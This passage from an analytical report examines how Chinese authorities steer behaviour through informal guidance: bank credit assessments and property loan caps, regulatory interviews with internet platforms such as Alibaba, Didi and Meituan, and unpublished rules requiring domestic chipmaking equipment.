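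The assessment measures "broad credit", which includes loans, securities and other investments, so the product in the example above now counts. In the assets and liabilities category, growth in broad credit has a weight of 60%, growth in entrusted loans 15% and growth in borrowing from other financial institutions 25%. In January 2017 the central bank added wealth management products to the measure. These are investments that banks sell to savers and often keep off their balance sheets.

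The category of assets and liabilities has little force by itself. A bank that scored zero there and 100 everywhere else would average 86 and still get a B. Fast growth hurts a bank mainly through the capital category. The central bank requires more capital from a bank whose broad credit grows faster than official targets for economic growth and inflation imply. In simplified form, the extra requirement is

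*b* = *β* × (*g* − *t*),

where *g* is the bank's broad credit growth, *t* is the sum of the two targets and *β* sets how steeply the requirement rises. If *t* is 10%, *g* is 25% and *β* is 0.4 (an illustrative figure), the bank needs extra capital worth 6% of its risk-weighted assets. If it does not have enough, it can fail the capital indicator and drop straight to a C.

The direct financial penalty for a low score is modest. In Zheng's example, the central bank normally pays 1.62% on the reserves it requires banks to hold, but pays a tenth more to a bank with an A and a tenth less to a bank with a C. A large bank with 10 trillion yuan of deposits would hold 1.65 trillion yuan in reserves at the 16.5% requirement of the time, so dropping from a B to a C would cost it about 2.7 billion yuan a year. At the 2015 margin of 2.2 percentage points, it could earn that much from about 120 billion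 yuan of extra loans, or 1.2% of its deposits. Zheng calls the rewards and penalties meaningful, but they would deter only small excesses. The score may also affect whether officials approve a bank's new products, which is probably the greater threat.

The assessment left officials a lot of discretion. The central bank or its local branches decide what counts as irrational pricing, and such pricing alone can earn a bank a C. The credit policy category also gives points to banks that support the sectors officials favour, so officials can now lower a bank's score for ignoring requests that once carried no fixed penalty. The central bank also continued window guidance, writing in its report for the third quarter of 2016 that it was strengthening the practice while carrying out the new assessment.

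### The property loan caps

Property lending also moved from guidance to rules. Officials had used window guidance to warn banks against making property loans at various times since 1998. According to Bloomberg's *China to cap bank loans to real estate to curb systematic risk* (2020), several years of property curbs had done little to discourage buyers. On the last day of 2020, the central bank and the banking regulator announced their first caps on property loans.

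The People's Bank of China's *Establishing the Real Estate Loan Concentration Management System for Banking Financial Institutions* (2020), a notice issued jointly with the banking regulator, caps property loans and personal mortgages as shares of a bank's yuan loans. The caps differ across five grades of bank, according to Xinhua's *China tightens regulation for loans to real estate sector* (2020). They range from 40% for property loans and 32.5% for mortgages at large banks to 12.5% and 7.5% at small village banks, according to the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2021).

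The notice deals with several weaknesses of unpublished guidance. Every bank can see its own ceiling and those of its competitors. A bank above its ceiling had a month to submit a plan for getting below it and has to report its progress every quarter. Banks that were over by up to two percentage points had two years to comply, and those further over had four, though officials could grant extensions. Local offices can raise or lower the ceilings for smaller banks by up to 2.5 percentage points.

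Regulators can respond to violations by requiring a bank to hold more capital or by raising the risk weight of its property loans, which is the share of each loan that counts when they calculate its required capital. If a bank must hold capital worth 10% of its weighted assets, raising the weight from 50% to 75% increases the capital required for a 100-yuan loan from 5 yuan to 7.5. Chinese law does not allow a notice to create new penalties, so it makes sense that regulators relied on capital requirements, which they already set.

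The caps seem to have changed what banks did, at least at first. Caixin's *Real estate lending caps will stay in place central bank says* (2021) cites a securities firm's estimate that property's share of bank loans fell from 28.7% in December 2020 to 27.4% in June 2021. Some banks stopped offering mortgages from May. Banks rarely turn away mortgage customers by choice, so this is better evidence that the caps were binding than the fall in property's share of loans, which weaker demand could also have caused. But some smaller banks moved to take the market share that larger ones were giving up, as Horiuchi described in Japan, although the caps on small banks limited this displacement.

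A ratio is also a fairly loose limit, because the amount it allows rises with a bank's total lending. A bank with 1 trillion yuan of loans, 430 billion of them in property, is three percentage points over a 40% cap. If its total lending grows by 10%, the cap allows 440 billion yuan of property loans, so the bank can comply without reducing them. Both ratios cover only loans, so they exclude an investment product backed by a developer's debt, like the one in the example above, just as an informal quota would have. Publishing a limit does not close this gap unless officials also broaden what they count, as they did in the Macro-Prudential Assessment.

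Officials can also loosen a published rule informally, by checking compliance less. In June 2026, Trivium China's *Regulators relax oversight of banks' property-related lending* (2026) reported that Beijing was "quietly relaxing" its oversight of the system that includes the caps. Officials still turn to published rules when they want to change how banks lend. Caixin's *China Overhauls Real Estate Credit Rules in Shift Away From Presale Model* (2026) describes August 2026 guidelines that extend the maximum mortgage term to 40 years and bar banks from issuing loans on presold homes until builders have finished them.

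### Telling banks to lend more

Guidance probably works less well when officials want banks to lend more. A bank can obey a ceiling on its own by refusing loans, but to meet a minimum it needs borrowers who want the money and can repay it, and it bears the loss if they default. It can also pad the figures easily, for example by making a short-term loan just before the reporting date to a company that doesn't need the money.

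China's guidance encouraged lending from late 2014 to mid-2016, according to the index that Chen, Funke and colleagues compiled, but banks' response was lukewarm. Producer prices fell for 54 months in a row, until September 2016, which made loans to manufacturers riskier, and banks put much of their money into bonds, shares and other investments. They did lend more to some of the borrowers officials favoured. The People's Bank of China reported that loans to small and micro businesses grew by 13.9% in 2015, compared with about 11% for large companies and 9% for medium-sized ones.

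Guidance may not have caused that growth. In 2015 the central bank also cut the benchmark one-year lending rate by 1.25 percentage points, lent 75 billion yuan to support small businesses, and lowered reserve requirements further for banks that lent enough to small firms and farms. These measures rewarded banks for doing what officials asked, and banks might have responded to them without any guidance.

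Guidance probably restrains lending better than it stimulates it, but the case for this rests more on banks' incentives than on measured results. The credit surge of 2008–09 doesn't show the effect of encouragement alone, because the lending limits ended and the stimulus plan began at the same time. Several economists whom Angrick and Yoshino cite argue that Japan's window guidance worked better when money was tight, but in easy periods officials were mostly approving the banks' own plans, so Japan isn't a clean test either. The statistical work on China doesn't settle the question, because its five-point index assumes that a step towards encouragement has the same effect as an equal step towards restraint.

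### When compliance lasted

Guidance lasted longest when it went to a few large banks that did most of the lending. Japan's 13 city banks dominated the market, so officials could deal with each bank separately and still reach much of the country's credit. China's central bank began with a similar advantage in the four big state-owned banks, but much of the later evasion happened at other banks, which had less reason to defer to the central bank.

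Frequent data helped only when it covered what officials cared about. Zheng writes that between 2009 and 2015 China's central bank could see banks' loans clearly but lacked the resources and instruments to track their other investments. Banks could therefore easily keep their reported lending low by shifting credit into those investments.

Cheap central bank credit gave the Bank of Japan strong influence over city banks because they needed it every quarter. As bond markets grew, the Bank supplied more of its money by buying bonds, and this influence probably weakened.

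The force of lending guidance seems to have depended most on borrowers having few other sources of money. In Japan, the recipients, the quarterly quotas and the cheap credit all stayed in place. Guidance still lost force as companies gained other sources of money, although officials also pressed less hard in the later years. In China, credit moved through trust companies and entrusted loans while the central bank kept its power over the banks.

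## Regulatory interviews with China's internet platforms

Chinese officials who want an internet platform to change course usually summon its executives to a regulatory interview. Platforms don't borrow from their regulators, so officials lack the central bank's power to punish a disobedient bank through routine dealings. The pressure comes from the chance that officials will next open a formal case under a law broad enough to cover something the company does.

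### From summons to investigation

In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration set out a procedure for interviewing online news services. Officials must tell the company in advance what the meeting is about, send at least two people and keep a record. A company that then fails to make the required changes can face a warning, a fine, a suspension or the loss of its licence, and one summoned several times can expect heavier punishment.

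Other agencies work in a similar way, though they often skip steps:

1. The agency summons one company, or several competitors together, and often announces the meeting.
2. Officials describe the conduct they object to and name the laws it may break.
3. They set a deadline for correcting it.
4. The company publishes a promise to comply.
5. Officials inspect the company again or ask it for written reports.
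6. If the result does not satisfy them, they open a formal investigation, which can end in a fine.

Courts decline cases about guidance, so a company can normally sue only over the last step in the process. Since August 2022, the Anti-Monopoly Law has expressly allowed officials to summon the head of a company suspected of breaking it and ask them to propose improvements.

A company that abuses a dominant market position must pay a fine of between 1% and 10% of its previous year's sales, and officials decide where in that range the fine falls. For a company with sales of 450 billion yuan, the fine could be anywhere from 4.5 billion to 45 billion yuan. An executive at an interview therefore has good reason to think about how the company's response will look later.

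### Alibaba and the 34 platforms

On 10 April 2021 China's State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms, a practice known as "pick one of two". The fine was 4% of Alibaba's 2019 domestic sales of about 456 billion yuan. The regulator also issued a guidance letter with the fine, asking Alibaba to review its own conduct and submit a compliance report every year for three years.

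The letter was administrative guidance, so Alibaba could formally have ignored it. Alibaba publicly accepted the fine, and in August 2024 the regulator announced that the company had completed its three years of correction and ended the practice. But the penalty decision had already ordered Alibaba to stop, so the letter may have added little beyond the reports. Having just paid 18 billion yuan, Alibaba was unlikely to risk a second case to avoid writing them.

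The fine probably had more influence on other platforms. Three days later the market regulator, the internet regulator and the tax administration called in 34 platform companies, among them Baidu, ByteDance, JD.com and Meituan. Officials gave them one month to find and correct their own violations and told them to publish pledges, which the market regulator posted on its website within days. Officials said they would inspect the companies after the month ended and severely punish any platform still forcing merchants to choose between platforms.

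Meituan, which runs China's largest food delivery service, was among the first to publish a pledge. On 26 April, less than two weeks after the meeting, the regulator began investigating it for the same practice, and in October fined it about 3.44 billion yuan, or 3% of its domestic sales. The case concerned conduct going back to 2018, so it does not show that Meituan broke its pledge. But the other companies learned from it, before their month was up, that a pledge would not protect them from a case over past conduct.

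Exclusive terms help a large platform keep merchants away from smaller competitors, so the biggest of the 34 platforms had something to lose by giving them up. The demand to drop them is therefore a better candidate for guidance that was binding in practice than a demand companies would have met anyway. The pledges are weak evidence of this, because a company can publish one with almost no effort.

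Regulators had also spent the previous months showing that they would enforce old law. The antitrust guidelines for platforms, which appeared in draft in November 2020, warned companies to report deals involving variable interest entities, the contract structures through which foreign investors hold stakes in Chinese internet companies. The duty to report mergers dated from 2008, but officials had long let these structures pass. By late March the regulator had fined 13 companies for failing to report such deals, according to Freshfields' *China steps up enforcement in the platform economy sector* (2021), a law firm's briefing. The law then capped these fines at 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform, but companies now had to assume that officials would enforce the duty.

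### Didi's listing in New York

The ride-hailing company Didi began trading in New York on 30 June 2021 after raising about $4.4 billion. A few days later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that China's internet regulator had suggested weeks earlier that Didi postpone the listing and examine the security of its network. Officials reportedly feared that disclosures to US authorities could expose Didi's data. They did not order Didi to wait, and it went ahead. Didi said it had not known before the listing that the regulator would put it under review, but that statement does not address whether anyone had asked it to wait.

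On 2 July the regulator opened a cybersecurity review and barred Didi from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove the app. Didi's shares fell by about a fifth on 6 July, the next trading day. In July 2022 the regulator fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, more than 4% of its previous year's revenue, and fined its chairman and its president 1 million yuan each. By then Didi had delisted from the New York Stock Exchange.

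If the newspaper's account is right, Didi treated a suggestion as optional because it came without an order, while investors were waiting and billions of dollars were at stake. Didi also had little way to estimate the penalty. The regulator later justified the fine partly under the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in September and November 2021, after Didi had listed, although it said that Didi's violations had continued after that. A company deciding whether to follow guidance may therefore have to consider laws that have not yet taken effect.

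Other companies reacted before any new rule existed. LinkDoc, a medical data company, shelved its New York listing within about a week of the review. Officials then made the suggestion a requirement. Since February 2022, platforms holding personal information on more than a million users have had to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad.

### The food delivery price war

In early 2025 JD.com and Alibaba moved into food delivery and began subsidizing orders, and Meituan matched them. The regulator summoned all three companies in May and July, but according to Huanqiu's *三大外卖平台集体表态* (2026), the subsidies continued.

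The second interview followed a sharp escalation on 2 July, when Alibaba's instant-delivery service launched a 50 billion yuan campaign that included weekly coupons worth 188 yuan (TechNode, 2025). The regulator called in the companies on 18 July. It urged them to "engage in rational competition" (Xinhua, *China urges rational competition among food delivery firms*, 2025) and cited the laws on e-commerce, unfair competition and food safety. Officials announced no deadline and did not say what size of subsidy would count as irrational. On 1 August the companies published promises to plan subsidies better and avoid selling far below cost (Cheng, *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting*, 2025). In September the regulator was still warning them, and it presented their commitments as a result of the talks (Caixin Global, 2025).

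The accounts show that spending rose. Meituan's marketing costs grew from about 22.5 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2025 to 33.8 billion in the third, the quarter of the July interview and the August promises. Its core local business, of which food delivery is the largest part, lost 14.07 billion yuan in that quarter. The three companies' extra marketing costs came to 156.8 billion yuan in the last three quarters of 2025, according to a state television programme, *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026). That figure overstates the subsidies because marketing costs also cover things other than food delivery, but the subsidies almost certainly rose.

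Detection was not the obstacle, since any official with a phone could see the coupons. The difficulty was that each company would lose customers by stopping first. Suppose two platforms each choose whether to subsidise, and that their quarterly profits in billions of yuan are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B subsidises | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A subsidises** | A −10, B −10 | A +6, B −15 |
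| **A stops** | A −15, B +6 | A +3, B +3 |

A and B would each be 13 billion better off if both stopped subsidising. But A earns 5 billion more by subsidising if B also subsidises, and 3 billion more if B stops. In this example, officials therefore need a bigger threat to end the price war than to keep it from resuming. The expected penalty must exceed 5 billion to make A stop while B continues, but only 3 billion to keep A from starting again once both have stopped.

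The formal penalties for subsidies were far smaller than these sums. Selling below cost breaks the Anti-Monopoly Law only if a dominant company does it without good reason, and JD.com and Alibaba were challengers in this market. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids platforms to force merchants to sell below cost, but the maximum fine is 2 million yuan. Meituan spent that much on marketing about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2025. The regulator had no case in 2025 comparable to the one it had in 2021, when it had just fined a company 4% of its sales for the conduct it was complaining about.

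Platforms could also shift the cost of a discount to merchants. Beijing Business Today's *叫停“倒贴抢市场”* (2026) describes a 42.90 yuan order for which the customer paid 0.01 yuan. The platform paid 14.99 yuan of the discount and the merchant paid 27.90. An official who looked only at the platform's subsidy would have missed about two-thirds of the discount. Merchants who refused to take part risked losing their place in the app's listings.

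### What followed in 2026

On 9 January 2026 the office of the State Council's committee on monopoly and unfair competition opened an investigation of the whole food delivery market under the Anti-Monopoly Law. It cited concerns about price wars, heavy subsidies and manipulation of user traffic (Cheng, 2026, *China launches antitrust review of food delivery sector*). The office was studying competition in the market and did not accuse any company of an offence. All three companies welcomed the investigation the same day, and Meituan said it had spoken out against self-defeating competition six times in the past year.

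In February the market regulator summoned seven platform operators, including Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Meituan, and told them to keep their promotions within the law. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) suggests that the meeting concerned the "red envelopes", or gifts of money, that companies had given out to promote AI products before the Chinese New Year. If so, officials were trying to restrain AI companies with the same method that had failed to stop meal discounts a few months earlier.

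In April, the regulator fined seven platforms a total of 3.59 billion yuan for failing to vet food sellers, not for their subsidies (Cheng, 2026, *Seven food platforms penalized 3.6b yuan*). Caixin Global (2026) reports that Pinduoduo, an online marketplace, was fined 1.52 billion yuan and Meituan 746 million. It also reports that Pinduoduo obstructed investigators and that one employee swallowed a note during questioning. The investigation began in July 2025, the same month as the second interview about subsidies. Neither account shows that officials used the food safety case to put pressure on subsidies, but a company under investigation has more reason to cooperate on other matters.

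Ten draft rules on the subsidies were released on 17 June and were open for comment until 17 July. Xinhua's *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为* (2026) reports that they would bar platforms from using long-running, large subsidies to restrict competition, from forcing merchants to take part or bear the cost, and from selling below cost. Platforms would have to publish details of a campaign before and after it. A document of this rank must rely on existing laws for its penalties, and the draft cites five, so it would make violations easier to identify but would not increase the fines. In late November, the business site Huxiu's *美团想起来自己是开公司的了* (2026) still described the limits as planned.

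By then subsidies had fallen. Meituan's results, as Huxiu and 凤凰网财经's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026) report them, changed as follows:

| Meituan, third quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing costs, billion yuan | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Marketing costs as a share of revenue | Over 35% | Over 23% |
| Operating result of core local business, billion yuan | −14.07 | +5.70 |

JD.com and Alibaba also reduced their losses, according to Huxiu. Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, called the quarter a turning point for the industry and said subsidies were becoming more rational.

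It is harder to say how much the regulators contributed. Meituan had already returned to profit in the second quarter, which ended two weeks after the draft rules appeared, so the draft can't explain much of the recovery. The timing of the January investigation makes an effect more plausible. But the companies had also spent heavily, with state television putting the profits lost in 2025 at about 173 billion yuan, and they may have wanted to stop anyway. Even without a credible threat of a fine, an official inquiry could have helped them stop by giving each some assurance that the others would too. In that case the guidance would have solved a coordination problem without forcing any company to act against its preference, so it would not be binding as defined here.

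The regulator has continued to open formal cases against these companies in other markets. China Money Network's *China Launches Antitrust Probe on Alibaba and Meituan Units* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the regulator's Beijing branch began investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba over hotel and travel bookings. Officials had recently punished Trip.com, the largest travel platform, for abuse of dominance. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, they confiscated 1.658 billion yuan of income and imposed a fine of 3.522 billion yuan. The fine alone was 7.5% of Trip.com's domestic sales, almost double the proportion Alibaba was fined.

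### Why enforcement swings

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote *High Wire* (2024) about China's regulation of technology companies, argues that the shift from tolerance to aggressive regulation in 2020–21 happened because top leaders hold the power to decide but know little about what is happening below them. For years they favoured the platforms, the companies lobbied hard and regulators had little incentive to act, so problems built up. Once a crisis loomed, the leaders mobilised every agency at once, and each rushed to show results. Courts, which provide little check on agencies, did not stop them from going too far. Zhang wrote in the HKU Bulletin (2022) that the shift took only "a few short months".

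Zhang's account helps to explain why similar interviews produced different results. Executives take officials' warnings less seriously in a lax period, because the threatened case rarely comes, but may do more than officials ask in a harsh one, because they can't tell where enforcement will stop. The 34 companies met officials in 2021, three days after a record fine, while the food delivery companies met them in 2025, when the government was trying to restore private companies' confidence. But the demands were also very different. In 2021 officials wanted companies to stop forcing merchants into exclusive deals, which the regulator had just punished, whereas in 2025 they wanted "rational" subsidies, a term with no legal definition. Because both the period and the demand changed, these cases cannot show which mattered more.

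Parts of the crackdown look more like long-term policy than a sudden swing. Graham Webster, one of several China specialists whose views ChinaFile collected, notes that the data security and personal information laws came out of long-running legislative work. Another contributor expects the limits on monopolistic practices to last, noting that the antitrust bureau was raised in rank in November 2021. The 2026 Trip.com fine supports this reading, since officials imposed a heavier proportional penalty than they had at the height of the campaign. A lasting increase in the regulator's capacity would make its informal requests more credible even in years with little enforcement.

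In a Project Syndicate interview, republished by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute as *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang argues that the crackdown entrenched the dominant companies and drove investors away. Project Syndicate puts the loss in the companies' market value at more than $1 trillion.

The loss of investment has some statistical support. In *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues studied what happened after the platform guidelines took effect on 7 February 2021, using data on 19,196 companies and 16,984 investments from the 12 months before and after. They sorted the companies into 168 industries and compared the 41 in which six large platforms (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD.com) had a strong presence with the other 127.

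The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes. With *Y* as the average number of investments, the estimated effect is

(*Y* in the 41 industries after − before) − (*Y* in the 127 industries after − before).

To use invented numbers again, if investments fell from 10 to 7 a month in the first group and from 10 to 9 in the second, the estimate would be −2. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all industries equally, such as the pandemic, provided that investment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

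Rong and colleagues found that venture capital investment fell and competition weakened in industries where the big platforms were present, the opposite of what the regulator had wanted. Investment also fell in related markets that the platforms could no longer enter. This suggests that when officials signal hostility to large companies, investors avoid smaller ones too, perhaps because a start-up that succeeds may be the next target.

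I would not attribute all of this to the guidelines.

The 41 industries include education services and game development. In the summer of 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and sharply cut the hours that minors may play online games. Both measures fell within the study's 12 months and would have deterred investors on their own. The choice of platforms is also open to question, because Rong and colleagues report that they tried longer and shorter lists and settled on six because that number produced an effect. This makes a finding of an effect more likely. The study covers the guidelines, the fines and the surrounding campaign together, so it can't isolate the effect of any interview or document.

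### The compliance guidelines of 2025

In November 2025 China's market regulator published draft antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms. The regulator said the guidelines aim to promote innovation and healthy development and impose no binding obligations, according to *China issues draft antitrust compliance guidelines for internet platforms* (Cheng, 2025). The draft describes eight situations, drawn from past cases, in which a platform risks breaking the law, including some that involve algorithms, the pricing of services and the allocation of user traffic. It also encourages companies to review their own conduct, oversee their algorithms more closely and set up ways to report risks internally.

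The draft warns against "pick one of two" and sales below cost, among other things. Regulators fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan for the first, so a dominant platform can hardly ignore that passage, whatever the document's status. The draft also gives advice on internal reviews and reporting, but a company isn't fined simply for lacking a good compliance department. A platform might still follow that advice to learn about a problem before officials do, or to have something to show them at an interview.

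The regulator took a similar approach to food delivery in December 2025, when it released a recommended national standard covering platform fees, sales tactics and the treatment of couriers. According to *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025), Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's Taobao immediately said they would apply it voluntarily. They had promised restraint on subsidies just as quickly four months earlier.

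## Unpublished conditions for chip plants and state-funded data centres

Officials can attach a condition to their approval of a chip factory and wait for the chipmaker to comply, because it can't build without that approval. A food delivery company doesn't need the market regulator's permission to hand out coupons, so officials who dislike the coupons have to pursue the company. In 2025 Chinese officials reportedly set two conditions on projects that needed their approval or their money, both meant to move spending from foreign to Chinese suppliers. One covers chipmaking machines, and the other covers the AI chips in data centres.

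### The 50% equipment rule

Chinese chipmakers that add capacity must show that at least half of the new equipment is Chinese-made. Three people familiar with the rule described it to Reuters in late December 2025, in a report that GDN Online carried. No public document contains the rule, and the industry ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions. The people described a procedure with these steps:

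1. A chipmaker that wants to build or expand a plant seeks state approval.
2. Officials tell it that at least half of the equipment must be Chinese.
3. The company proves this through its procurement tenders, the bidding process in which it chooses suppliers.
4. Officials typically reject an application that falls short. They are more flexible when supplies are tight, and they relax the requirement for advanced production lines.

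Tenders make good evidence because they identify the supplier of each machine. Officials don't have to look for violations, since the applicant submits the proof. In the model from the first section, the chance of detecting open refusal, *p*, is therefore close to one, and the lever, *L*, is everything the company would have earned from the plant.

The rule has a weak legal basis because agencies may not add conditions to a permit even in a published normative document. A company can also sue over a refused permit. But officials can give another reason for the refusal, and the company will need their approval again for its next plant.

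It is unclear whether "half" means half of the machines or half of the money spent on them. Asia Times quotes a columnist, writing under a pen name, who says that chipmakers must promise half of their equipment budgets to Chinese suppliers, and that officials delay approvals or cut subsidies and tax benefits for companies that miss the target. Reuters' sources mentioned only the approvals.

The Chinese research firm JiWei estimates that Chinese tools made up 35% of installed equipment in 2025 but only about 23% of spending on new equipment, according to *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026). If both figures cover the same machines, the average Chinese tool costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one, and a plant that bought equal numbers of each would spend only about 36% of its equipment budget on Chinese tools. A company could therefore comply much more cheaply with a rule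 that counts machines than with one that counts spending, by buying many inexpensive Chinese tools.

A chipmaker could also evade the rule after winning approval. The reported check covers what the company buys, so it could install Chinese machines and still do most of the work on imported ones. Idle machines are expensive, though, so this would make sense only if the Chinese tools performed badly.

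### Why the exceptions follow technical limits

A chip plant builds up each chip layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Other machines then develop the pattern, deposit thin films of material, polish the surface and etch away what the design doesn't need, and the cycle starts again. Chinese toolmakers are strong in some of these steps and almost absent from others. Asia Times gives these estimates of their share of the equipment in each step:

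| Equipment | Chinese suppliers' share in China |
|---|---|
| Removal of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) | Above 80%, mainly on mature lines |
| Etching | 50–60% on mature lines |
| Cleaning | 50–60% |
| Thermal processing | 30–40% |
| Thin-film deposition | 20–30% |
| Polishing | 15–25% |
| Coating and developing | Below 10% |
| Ion implantation | Below 5% |
| Lithography | Below 5% |

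World market shares show a similar gap. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) puts the Chinese share of global sales in 2025 at 12.6% for polishing tools, 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools, and 0.2% for lithography tools.

These gaps determine how hard the rule is to meet. Suppose that a plant must spend a fraction *m* of its budget on machines that no Chinese company makes well enough. If the rule counts money, the share of the remaining budget that must go to Chinese tools is

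*s* = 0.5 / (1 − *m*).

If a plant has to import 25% of its equipment, it must buy two-thirds of the rest in China to meet a 50% domestic requirement. If it has to import 40%, it must buy 83% of the rest in China, and above 50% it can't comply. More advanced chips need more precise machines, which raises the share a plant has to import, so an inflexible 50% rule would block the most advanced plants first.

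Rejecting an application for a mature line does the state little harm, since the company can change its suppliers and apply again. Rejecting a line for which Chinese tools don't exist would deprive the country of chips from a plant that officials want, so the threat would not be credible. The waivers therefore probably reflect the limits of officials' leverage as much as any generosity towards chipmakers. They also mean that the rule has the least effect on the plants that matter most for compute. KrASIA's *China targets 70% advanced domestic silicon wafer use by 2026* (2026), an article from Nikkei Asia, describes chipmakers rapidly expanding capacity to supply AI with chips roughly equal to the 7- and 5-nanometre generations (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Lines for these chips are the most likely to need exemptions.

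The same article reports a similar "unspoken mandate" for silicon wafers. The government wants Chinese suppliers to provide more than 70% of chipmakers' wafers by the end of 2026. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that the remaining 30% would stay open to foreign companies because advanced chips still need their wafers. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that China met about half of its demand for 12-inch wafers in 2025, so this target is closer to being met than the equivalent one for lithography.

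Flash memory makers can meet the equipment rule more easily than processor makers. Newer generations of flash stack more layers, so etching and deposition become the difficult steps, and a plant can use the same lithography machines for several generations. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold* describes a new plant of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest flash maker, as the first leading-edge memory plant to meet the requirement. The plant still depends on imported lithography machines.

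The exceptions will probably shrink as Chinese tools improve. In July 2026 China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026) covered a report that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion lithography machines, which only a few foreign manufacturers had supplied. If the machines work well in volume production, officials could require applicants who now get waivers to use them. One of Reuters' sources said the authorities prefer a Chinese share far above 50% and eventually want plants to use only Chinese equipment.

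### What the rule changed

JiWei's figure for the Chinese-made share of installed equipment rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The figure is described as the share of tools already in Chinese plants, but a ten-point rise in one year is hard to believe for all installed tools. Even if half of all new tools had been Chinese-made, the total number of tools would have had to grow by two-thirds to produce that rise. The figure more likely covers tools that plants installed during the year.

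In either case the rule can explain only a small part of the increase. Reuters' sources said in December 2025 that officials had been telling applicants about it "in recent months", and chipmakers need time to order and install machines. Revenue at Chinese toolmakers was also growing quickly before then. In the first half of 2025 it rose by 30% at Naura, the largest, and by 44% at its rival AMEC. A year later nine of ten listed toolmakers reported growth of between 13.9% and 49.1%, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). The two sets of companies differ, but growth did not obviously accelerate after the rule.

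US export controls are the main competing explanation. A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, the country's largest contract manufacturer, preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance until new US restrictions in 2023 left them no choice. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) also credit foreign restrictions with speeding up the growth of Chinese toolmakers. The article adds that a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment sent more buyers to local suppliers.

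The state's own campaign for domestic chip production is older than both. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* dates its most ambitious phase to 2014 and 2015, and cites an estimate of $150 billion in public funding. The campaign aimed for China to make 70% of its chips by the end of 2025.

These causes are difficult to separate in YMTC's case. Its third plant has bought just over half of its equipment in China, as one would expect if the company bought only as many Chinese tools as it had to. But in December 2022 the US government put YMTC on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. People familiar with the company told Reuters in April 2026 that it had worked more closely with Chinese suppliers since the listing. Li's *China's YMTC aims for fully local chip production, but can it deliver?* cites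 market sources who expected in October 2025 that the plant would use only Chinese equipment. The actual share may therefore reflect what Chinese suppliers could deliver.

YMTC wants at least 60% Chinese equipment in its next plant, and possibly 70%, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026). The company plans to start construction in 2027 and had not yet placed formal orders in November 2026. The 50% threshold can't directly explain a plan for 60%, though YMTC may know that officials want more than the minimum.

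Sales of foreign tools that chipmakers may still legally import would be better evidence, because export controls can't explain a fall in those. Reuters reported that the rule leads manufacturers to choose Chinese suppliers even for such tools. Company results are too broad to confirm this:

- Five large Japanese toolmakers' combined sales in China fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*. This fits the rule, but Japan also restricts some exports, and Chinese companies had stockpiled foreign machines.
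- The American toolmaker Lam Research earned 35% of its revenue in China in the quarter to September 2026, down from 43% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) reports that Lam blames US licence rules. China's share had been only 26% in the previous quarter, so it moves a lot for other reasons too.
- ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, expected China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026 and described demand there as strong, according to Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. Continued imports are what one would expect if officials exempt the machines that China can't make.

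The controls also lower the cost of compliance, *C*, because a chipmaker that fears losing its American supplier already has a reason to try a Chinese one. Without the controls, the same rule would probably have needed more waivers and met more evasion. The combined effect of the controls and the rule is therefore not simply the sum of their separate effects.

Naura is testing its etching tools on one of SMIC's 7-nanometre lines, after recently installing them successfully at 14 nanometres. One of Reuters' sources said the rule had accelerated this, which is the best evidence that the rule itself mattered. The claim is plausible, since a chipmaker has little reason to spend engineers' time on an unproven tool when it can buy a proven one. But it is one person's judgement, and Naura was already gaining experience by replacing worn parts in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service.

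Estimates of what compliance costs chipmakers are similarly thin. The pseudonymous columnist in Asia Times expects production costs to rise by about 5% to 8%. Another commentator cites engineers who think efficiency could fall by 20% to 30% in the short run, and doubts that all chipmakers will survive the transition. Chipmakers seem to be coping so far. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese contract manufacturers ran mature lines at full capacity and raised their prices in the first half of 2026. Strong demand may be hiding the cost. If so, a downturn would make the cost more visible and the rule less welcome.

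### Domestic chips in state-funded data centres

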